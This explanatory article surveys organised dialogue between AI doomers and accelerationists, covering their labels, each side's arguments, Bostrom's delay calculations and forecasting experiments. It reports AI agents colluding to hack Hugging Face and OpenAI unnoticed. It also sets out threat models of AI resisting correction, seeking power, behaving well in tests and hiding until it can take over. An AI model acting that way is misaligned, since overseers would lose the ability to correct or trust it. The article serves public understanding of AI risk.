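# Structured dialogue between AI doomers and accelerationists: what it has achieved and why the divide persists

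## The two camps and the kinds of organised dialogue between them

Structured dialogue between AI doomers and accelerationists brings the two camps together under agreed rules, in the hope that they will persuade each other, understand each other or at least find out what they disagree about. A doomer thinks there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. An accelerationist thinks that people should develop and spread AI faster, and that slowing it does more harm than good. Since 2008, members of both camps, and many people who belong to neither, have debated on stage and on blogs, made forecasts together, met privately and signed joint texts.

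By September 2026 the dispute had reached American national politics. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions. Eight days later, an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with a caption saying the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", Mathur reported in *P(doom)* (2026). Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement that funds much of the research on AI risk.

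### Where the labels came from

"Doomer" caught on as slang in discussions of peak oil. On internet forums in 2005, people who expected oil depletion to bring down industrial society argued with people who expected something milder, and both sides used the word. Hemenway wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (2010) that many in that community "chafe at the label", though he admitted that a lot of them, including himself, had an apocalyptic bent. In September 2018 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a cartoon of a depressed 23-year-old who became known as the Doomer, according to Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018). By 2023 supporters of faster AI were using the word disparagingly, along with "decel" (for decelerationist), for people who feared the technology.

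Few of the people called "doomers" have adopted the word. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, is unusual in calling himself an "AI doomer". TPR calls the worried researchers and campaigners "safetyists" and notes that other factions use "AI Doomers" derisively, often of effective altruists. Hostile writers can use the word very broadly. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* applies it both to activists who want to halt AI and to Anthropic, which is building it. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, prefers "doomsday cult", in remarks that appear in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

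"Accelerationist" also entered theory as a critic's word, coined by Benjamin Noys for writers who thought more capitalism and more technology would lead beyond capitalism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), Noys finds that fewer and fewer people claim the position. Far-right militants still use the word for violence they hope will tear society apart. It has also resurfaced among technology executives as effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which is the only one of these uses that concerns the dispute over AI.

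Four pseudonymous Twitter users launched e/acc at the end of May 2022 and took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys", as quoted in Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. The name is a play on effective altruism. Replies quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* suggest that early readers reacted with both enthusiasm and confusion. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist formerly at Google. He and his co-founder bayeslord had written an early statement of the movement's principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which describes markets and intelligence as products of the same physics that gave rise to life. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan put "e/acc" in their social media profiles. Accelerationists largely chose their name and doomers largely did not, so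 an organiser who advertises an event with both words is not treating the two sides equally.

### Who stands where in 2026

In September 2026, eNCA published *Doomers and boosters*, a who's who by the news agency AFP. Its doomers include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself about AI and has warned for about twenty years that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone; the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause. TPR adds Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* distinguishes the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and described the danger, from the effective altruists, who funded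 efforts to address it. The effective altruists' main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

AFP's list of accelerationists includes Andreessen and his firm Andreessen Horowitz; Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator; David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser; and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips. TPR separates the e/acc movement from a "tech right" that shares its impatience but argues from national rivalry with China. The two groups can differ widely, and may agree on little except that the doomers are wrong. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Sankar accuses the AI laboratories of wanting to build a "machine god" and asks instead for tools that make Americans richer.

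### P(doom)

P(doom) is shorthand for where someone stands: the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have first used the term in a 2009 LessWrong comment, and it spread after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%. Andreessen has said zero, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has said less than 0.01%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years.

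Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare because they rest on different definitions and assumptions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without giving a date. Hinton has given both a figure above 50%, based on his own reading of the arguments, and one of 10 to 20%, which allows for the views of people who disagree with him. Some people assume that someone will build human-level AI, while others include the chance that nobody will. Two people can therefore quote 50% and 20% without disagreeing, so an organiser who wants to know whether a dialogue changed their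 views has to specify the event, date and conditions beforehand.

### People who do not fit

A sceptic thinks AI catastrophe this century is very unlikely, or that transformative AI is far off, but doesn't necessarily want faster development. AFP places LeCun in the go-faster camp, but it reports only that he dismisses warnings of existential danger, which doesn't settle how fast anyone should build AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts.

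AI-ethics critics object to the question the two camps are debating. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is one of a group of critics who want to focus on biased hiring software, surveillance and exploited workers. Some of these critics regard talk of extinction as a distraction. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that run, in Mathur's list, from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres treats e/acc as an extension of these ideologies. On that view, doomers and accelerationists hold related ideologies, and a debate between them covers only a small part of the wider argument about AI.

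Populist opponents want restrictions, often for reasons that have little to do with extinction, so wanting to slow AI down does not make them doomers. In September 2026 Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. TPR reports that Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and to cut China off from American AI. Bannon's wing of the right is strongly concerned about job losses, child safety and corporate power.

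Company leaders who warn about AI while building it are the hardest to place. AFP lists Amodei as a doomer and notes that others call him a hypocrite, TPR puts him near the effective altruists, and Dossier's writer sees him as a corporate doomer with something to sell. A single company can also supply speakers for both sides of a dialogue. AFP places OpenAI under Sam Altman in its cautious middle, while TPR places OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the tech right.

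This suspicion affects whether dialogue is worth attempting. Accelerationists accuse doomers of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and Johnston (2026) answers in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders are amplifying the attacks. Ethan Zuckerman, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center in January 2024, thought both sides were sincere about a matter that could affect countless people. The formats described below mostly depend on at least the participants being sincere.

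### How each format is meant to work

In a staged debate, two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience, with a moderator and fixed speaking times. The speakers address the audience more than each other, and some organisers poll the audience before and after to measure any change in opinion. The format exposes many people to both cases in one evening, but it discourages speakers from changing their minds, because doing so on stage means losing the debate.

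In a written exchange, the opponents answer each other in posts or letters. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this way in 2008 about how suddenly AI might outgrow human control. Writing gives each side time to check a claim and quote the other exactly. It also lets either side skip an awkward point and answer an easier one, because nobody is there to insist on a reply.

Adversarial collaboration is the most demanding format. The opponents agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's view, then seek it together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman devised it to replace the academic routine of critique, reply and rejoinder. He tried it with Ralph Hertwig to study why many people judge a certain woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman blamed a mental shortcut, while Hertwig suspected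 that people were reading the word "and" differently from the experimenters. They designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

Cory Clark runs the Adversarial Collaboration Project with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and Penn Today's *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* describes their work. Clark gives the procedure in slides from the American Society for Nutrition (ASN, 2022). Researchers choose their adversary carefully and recruit a moderator whom both sides trust. They write down the disagreement and the competing positions, and keep rewriting until everyone accepts the wording. Under this rule of fair restatement, nobody goes on to the evidence until each side recognises its own view in the description. The two sides then settle the methods and preregister them, which means lodging the plan in public before any data come in.

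The order matters because these projects often fail when one partner's predicted result does not appear and she then says that a different test was the real one all along. Without a preregistered plan, her colleague cannot show that she has changed which test counts. Even with a plan, the work is slow, and many teams dropped out of the contest for adversarial collaborations that the blogger Scott Alexander ran in 2019. According to the reference article *Adversarial collaboration*, Tetlock considers the method least feasible when it is most needed, when opponents share no criteria for proving a view false, rely on weak substitutes for a decisive experiment and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness. He expects the method to help most in a "murky middle", where conditions are poor but not hopeless. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and both AI camps have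 political allies, so by his criteria this dispute is among the harder cases, though the method may work better on narrower questions within it.

The search for cruxes takes less work, and two people can do it in an afternoon. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute. In "double crux", a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, the partners look for a crux they share. Suppose one partner wants AI development slowed because she thinks safety tests will miss dangerous behaviour, and would drop the demand if she learned that the tests catch it. The other opposes a slowdown because he trusts the tests, and would accept one if they failed. They can then examine how well the tests work instead of arguing about the slowdown.

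Participants in an off-the-record conference usually accept the Chatham House Rule, under which they may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This lets a chief executive or a campaigner think aloud without being publicly quoted by name, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. In a jointly signed essay, rival authors publish the statements that all of them endorse and, if they are candid, the ones they could not agree on. The agreed statements are credible because each signatory has a veto, but for the same reason signatories are tempted to keep them vague.

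### Four results, and what would show each

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on his own method, Kahneman says, "People don't change their minds." If changed beliefs were the only result worth having, there would be little more to say about organised dialogue. To show that a dialogue changed beliefs, a researcher has to ask the same people the same precise question before and after it, and preferably again some months later. A comparison group helps, because news can also change the views of people who didn't take part. A swing in an audience vote shows that listeners changed their minds, but not whether either speaker did.

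Mutual understanding means that each side can state the other's reasons in terms the other accepts. Organisers can test it by asking participants to write the opposing case and having their opponents grade it, or by asking each side to predict the other's answers. It is much weaker evidence when participants say they found the event enlightening. Understanding can also improve while the gap in beliefs widens, when people discover that the other side sincerely holds the views it states.

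The evidence that a dialogue has clarified a disagreement is a document that lists the cruxes in words both sides accept and records how far each side says an answer would change its view. Joint action is the easiest result to observe, for example when opponents run an experiment together or support the same bill. It is harder to show that the dialogue produced it, since people who attack each other online may have favoured the same bill for years.

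A hypothetical example shows how these results can occur separately. Mira, a safety researcher, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 40%. Tom, an accelerationist investor, puts it at 1%. They meet weekly for two months, and neither changes their estimate, but they do agree on a test. Independent examiners will give a leading AI system a thousand long tasks, each with a clear limit on which computers it may use and an easy way to break that limit. The system fails if it breaks the limit in more than ten tasks. Mira thinks failure is 80% likely. She would raise her catastrophe estimate to 42.5% if the system failed and lower it to 30% if it passed. Tom thinks failure is 5% likely, and would raise his estimate to 10.5% or lower it to 0.5%.

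These figures are consistent, because a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks that outcome is. For Mira that is 0.8 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 40, and for Tom 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1. They are now 39 points apart, and would be 32 apart after a failure and 29.5 after a pass. The test is therefore a convergent crux, a question whose answer they expect to bring them closer together, although each is fairly sure of being proved right. Mira and Tom also agree to back a law that makes companies report every case of an AI system leaving its test environment. She wants the early warning, and he prefers a public record to rumours. A survey of their P(doom) before and after the dialogue would show no change, even though they had found a crux and agreed on a law.

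Tom is an accelerationist, but in many of the documented efforts the person in his role was a sceptic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and has no wish for speed may have favoured the reporting law from the start, so his signature is little evidence that an investor or an e/acc founder would sign. The test might also not work for accelerationists, because someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors could accept every figure in Mira's forecast and still not call the outcome doom.

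## What each camp argues and what it wants from the other

The doomers' fullest statement of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly, one premise at a time. The accelerationists' best-known text is Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. According to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023), he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

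### The doomers' case

MIRI starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that systems far beyond it may arrive soon. Its researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They note that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains. They also cite Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Once AI systems do AI research, they argue, each improvement could speed up the next.

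Accelerationists seldom dispute this. Andreessen expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". The doubt comes mostly from sceptics, such as those who call AI a normal technology, and from ordinary readers. A reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thinks most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe that anyone can or will build superintelligence. A better objection is that if systems stayed near the human level for a few years, people could study them and use them for safety work. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover seem about a third as likely. Another replied that guesses about such a window can't support much confidence. That is probably right, but it is also a reason not to be confident of doom.

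The doomers' next claim is that developers cannot reliably choose what such a system will pursue. Geoffrey Hinton, in a television interview that MIRI quotes, compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm processes data and produces networks that nobody fully understands. MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all, and MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving it that outer alignment hardly matters yet. MIRI's example is human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who crave sugar and fat. Those cravings led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise give an AI a preference that matches its developers'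 intentions only under training conditions.

Andreessen calls this line of thought a "category error". He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. MIRI has a good answer. The chess program Stockfish isn't alive and has no feelings, yet it works around every obstacle an opponent creates and keeps playing toward checkmate. By a "goal" MIRI means only this kind of persistence, and companies are trying to build more of it into their products because customers want AI that can finish long tasks.

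The comparison with evolution is easier to attack. Natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can notice a bad result and retrain the system. MIRI grants that deep learning is also much less random, but replies that training acts on behaviour, and that a system with goals its developers didn't intend would also behave well while they could still alter it. Lawfare's review of the book treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question that Yudkowsky and Soares do not, and perhaps cannot, settle.

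Doomers argue that a very capable system with goals its makers hadn't intended would have reason to gain resources and resist correction. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, compares AI systems to drivers who have different destinations but all need to refuel. MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. Switching it off or giving it a new goal would stop the ball, while more energy, computing power and control over its surroundings would make success more likely. This reasoning applies even if the AI has no hatred of people or survival instinct.

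This reasoning depends on the system's goal. A system that cared about one ball on one hill and nothing afterwards would have much less use for the rest of the planet. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have some preferences that no quantity of resources would satisfy. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), their review of the philosophical literature, and say that it holds "under certain assumptions".

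Some optimists cite Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one, and argue that a superintelligence might therefore prefer to trade with people. MIRI points out that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, just as people did not go on "trading" with horses after they had cars. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone if deployed. Permanent loss of control would still be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, but that is a different forecast from the one in the book's title.

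Whether the AI would win depends a lot on how quickly it could do experiments. MIRI imagines an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. It admits that they would not invent things ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. They could save some of that time by planning carefully and running simulations first, as the designers of space probes do, and by favouring tiny machines or microbes that operate quickly. Nobody knows how much time this would save. An AI that needed ten years of laboratory work would have to hide for ten years from people who were using other AI systems to look for it. Andreessen wants this sort of defensive effort in computer security, biological defence and other areas. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself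 undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively.

The last premise is that nobody gets a second attempt. Engineers usually learn by failing, but a failure here could kill the people who would learn from it. MIRI doubts that a system's good behaviour in safety tests, when it has no chance of taking over, reveals much about how it would behave if it had the chance. MIRI compares these tests to giving someone power in a board game, while he knows you are watching, to find out whether he would abuse real power.

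Andreessen finds this unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering the danger zone. "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a reply to the book by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a similar complaint in its title. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists their reply among the main critiques. These critics have a point, because if bad behaviour in a test confirms the danger and good behaviour may be deception, it is hard to see what result would reassure a doomer. But a claim can be hard to test and still be true. Bostrom's position falls between the two. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after someone has built a sufficiently capable system and before its general release, when researchers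 can study the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. MIRI could agree only if it believed that a confined system's behaviour is good evidence of how the same system would behave outside confinement.

How likely all this makes catastrophe depends on how the premises combine. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

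- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some misaligned systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
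- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, a figure Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. He thought four of the six steps were more likely than not, yet his estimate was still far below MIRI's. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also hard to cite in support of the book's conclusion. Both signed a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but someone who put the risk at 5% could sign it too.

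### The accelerationists' case

Andreessen first argues that human intelligence has raised living standards roughly 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and that AI will add to that intelligence in every field from medicine to climate. He says that important new technologies, from electric light to the internet, have always set off a moral panic. One recurring fear is mass unemployment, which he thinks rests on the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He reasons that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to produce. He concedes that the fear behind a panic may still be justified.

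MIRI replies that whoever built an earlier technology could then use it, while whoever builds a superintelligence doesn't "have" it in that sense. Andreessen's precedents are good evidence if AI stays a tool but weak evidence if it doesn't, so the argument from history depends on the earlier dispute over whether AI systems can have goals of their own. In either case, the historical record couldn't include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

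The founders of e/acc also make a broader argument for progress, based on their physics of life and markets. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they say that the universe favours whatever captures more free energy, and that their movement follows the "will of the universe". A respondent in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this the naturalistic fallacy, because even if the universe does tend one way, it doesn't follow that the tendency is good. That objection seems decisive against the physics as a moral argument, but it doesn't refute their practical claim that markets find good uses for a new technology better than planners do.

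Accelerationists also argue that delaying AI causes deaths. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 describes deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been slowed as a form of murder. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is hostile to both movements, the manifesto also celebrates a "techno-capital machine" that will carry humanity upwards if nobody restrains it. Doomers can accept that AI could cure diseases and still answer that narrower systems might find many of the cures without superintelligence, and that cures won't help anyone whom AI kills first.

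Many accelerationists rely on competition to prevent a single AI from seizing control. The e/acc founders appeal to a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness improves faster the more its members vary in fitness. They conclude that a society should let many approaches compete, and add that central control fails when the people at the top are corrupt or when information degrades on its way up to them. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, applies similar reasoning to AI safety. Its *Welcome New Players* treats a takeover by one dominant AI as the scenario to avoid above all. The hope is that a variety of systems would hold one another in check, somewhat as the branches of government do under the US constitution.

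Yudkowsky replies that powerful AIs with different goals could cooperate with each other and leave people out. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to both sides, warns that the checks might work well among the AIs while people faced something like an unchecked government. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a coalition of superintelligences that had already divided up the available resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers. The US constitution protects citizens partly because they vote and because officials need their cooperation. Competing AIs would protect people only if at least some of the powerful ones were on people's side, which requires a partial solution to alignment. TPR reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents recently worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting anyone. The episode shows that AI systems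 can collude, but it is weaker evidence about systems with rival owners because those agents all belonged to one company.

Accelerationists expect regulation to concentrate power. Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to two groups from the history of Prohibition: "Baptists", who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "Bootleggers", who made money from the ban. He says that reformers passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks are now much larger. He expects AI regulation to give the big AI companies a protected cartel. He thinks an outright ban would be even worse, because code is everywhere and only a world government that watched every computer could enforce the ban.

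The cartel argument is weak against MIRI, which wants to halt the biggest companies along with everyone else and suspects that their safety work often serves to ward off regulation. It is stronger against milder proposals, such as licences that only large companies could afford. The objection about enforcement does apply to MIRI, which wants governments to track the relevant hardware and restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. This would take far less surveillance than watching every computer, since the most advanced systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, but it would still give governments a new and intrusive power. Bostrom, who belongs to neither camp, also lists a drift towards totalitarian control among the ways a pause might go wrong.

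Finally, accelerationists say that a rival state will not wait. Andreessen thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and uses it for authoritarian control. The tech right, in which TPR places David Sacks, argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Jensen Huang has lately become one of the industry's main opponents of a slowdown. MIRI answers that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, so there is no race to win. This would be a good reason for both governments to stop if both believed it, but a government that thinks alignment is solvable, or suspects its rival of thinking so, still has a reason to race. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are level. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that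 the biggest data centres are idle.

### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to combine parts of both cases in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his position d/acc, with the "d" standing for defence, decentralisation and democracy. He wants to speed up technologies, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, that help defenders more than attackers. Like Andreessen, he distrusts concentrated power and thinks most technology has been very good for humanity, but unlike Andreessen he thinks superintelligent AI might kill everyone.

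In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin proposed rules that would make people legally liable for harm from AI. If those proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Doomers will doubt that air filters and secure software would hold off a superintelligence, and accelerationists will see the ability to cut computing power as the kind of central control that d/acc is supposed to avoid. But Buterin shares enough with each side to show that someone can like technology and still fear superintelligence.

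### What a year's delay is worth

The dispute over delay can be turned into a sum. As an illustration, suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence would put an end to death at once, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. The choice is between launching today and launching in a year. About 60 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Counting only people now alive, waiting therefore pays if a year of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. (When the risk is high, the bar is somewhat lower, because a failed launch would have killed many of those 60 million anyway.)

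If the 40% chance of catastrophe given by Mira, the hypothetical safety researcher, is the risk of launching today, a year of safety work would be worth the wait even if it removed only a fiftieth of that risk. For Tom, the investor who put the risk at 1%, the work would have to remove nearly three quarters of it. They could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause even if they agreed on every other assumption in the calculation.

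Bostrom works out a more detailed version, measured in years of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Someone who must choose between launching now and never launching therefore gains from launching at a risk *x* of universal death if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

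which holds for any risk below about 97%. The long lifespan does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life at the same quality, the limit would fall to 33%.

The choice over timing is more relevant, since few doomers want to give up superintelligence for ever. Bostrom's equations imply that waiting pays for as long as the risk is falling, per year, by more than

*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁,

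where *P* is the current risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. The first term is the share of people who die during the wait and whom a launch would have saved. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years people have left. That puts the bar at about 2.4 points when the risk is low and about 1.2 points when it is 50%. But the world's population is fairly young, so the actual death rate is less than a third of his figure. With the actual rate, the formula gives about 0.7 points at low risk, as in the simpler sum.

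Suppose next that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, with his own death rate, someone who starts at a 1% risk should launch immediately, someone who starts at 50% should wait about nine years, and someone who starts at 95% should wait about fifteen. Those who wait should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that the harm from ordinary deaths during further delay outweighs the benefit of the extra safety. If safety work removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the person at 50% should launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the delay.

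Doomers would dispute several of these inputs. MIRI thinks alignment could take generations of researchers and estimates that the initial risk is extremely high. More fundamentally, many doomers count future people. Extinction would end every later generation as well as this one, so they consider a 19% risk of it much worse than a 19% risk to a patient who is dying anyway. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. He opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning readers not to fixate on the numbers and reminding them that the paper leaves out other important factors. A reply in the paper's discussion, apparently by Bostrom, says he would not call the view that counts only existing people correct, or the one he endorses overall. These caveats did not placate the Swedish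 mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* treats the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Even a calculation for humanity as a whole can favour taking some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to take. He also noticed that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, which is worrying if such people make the decision.

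Accelerationists and sceptics would change other inputs. They generally start from a much lower risk, and they can also deny that a pause would reduce it. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire: research might move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If a pause doesn't reduce risk overall, no estimate of the initial danger can justify it. A sceptic might also doubt that superintelligence would stop people dying soon, or at all, in which case less would be lost by waiting. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also reduce that loss. Bostrom accepts that if people could foresee a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait as long as fifty years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

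His own advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. Accelerationists would get most of what they want until the system exists, but they would then be expected to stop just when it has become most valuable, and a doomer would ask who would enforce the pause.

### Where the camps part

| Question | Doomers | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
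| How fast will AI advance? | Perhaps from human level to far beyond it before anyone can adapt | Fast, which is welcome; it is mainly sceptics who expect slow progress |
| Whose goals will it pursue? | Goals that nobody chose | Its owners' goals, though the e/acc founders would also welcome non-biological successors |
| Could it overpower society? | Yes, alone or in league with other AIs | No, if many people and companies have powerful AI |
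| Will society respond in time? | Not without a halt, because the decisive evidence may come too late | Yes, through existing laws, new defences and markets |
| What does delay cost? | Little beside extinction, especially if future people count | Avoidable deaths and lost prosperity, every year |
| Whom should people trust with power? | No company or state with a superintelligence | Competing firms, and neither regulators nor Beijing |

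The last two questions are partly moral, so forecasting alone cannot settle them. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause, because only one of them gives moral weight to future generations or fears a world regulator more than a rogue AI.

Neither camp's main text is addressed mainly to the other. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. As a first step, it asks for an "off switch", meaning the infrastructure and agreed procedures to shut down the most advanced AI projects if necessary. It hopes opponents of a ban will accept this much, because an off switch would also help with smaller accidents, such as a network slowdown caused by AI systems stuck in a loop.

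Other worried people put more value on talking to industry. In his *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Scott Alexander describes "incrementalists" who think a moderate tone helps maintain good relations with academics, companies and officials. By his account, MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might turn against AI if someone stated the danger bluntly. Incrementalists therefore have more reason to accept a private meeting with accelerationists, while MIRI has more to gain from a large audience.

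Andreessen wants lawmakers to stop listening to the doomers. He calls AI risk an apocalypse cult and suggests that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", a view that leaves little reason to debate them. The e/acc founders ask their opponents to give up "fear-mongering" and let the market experiment. Huang wants light regulation. Andreessen does make two requests that doomers could take up in a dialogue. He asks them to offer a hypothesis that evidence could refute, and to put the effort they now spend seeking a ban into using AI for defence.

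## Two forecasting experiments that asked opponents to persuade each other

Andreessen asked doomers for a hypothesis that evidence could refute. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to judge them, has looked for something similar. In 2022 and 2023 it ran two experiments in which people who disagreed about AI risk gave numerical forecasts and argued about them. In the second, FRI also asked participants to work out what would change their minds. In both, the worried side mainly faced superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Most of these superforecasters were sceptical about AI catastrophe, and FRI recruited nobody as an accelerationist.

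### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited superforecasters and experts on several threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks. The participants worked together, and FRI gave them an incentive to share persuasive arguments with people who found their forecasts absurd.

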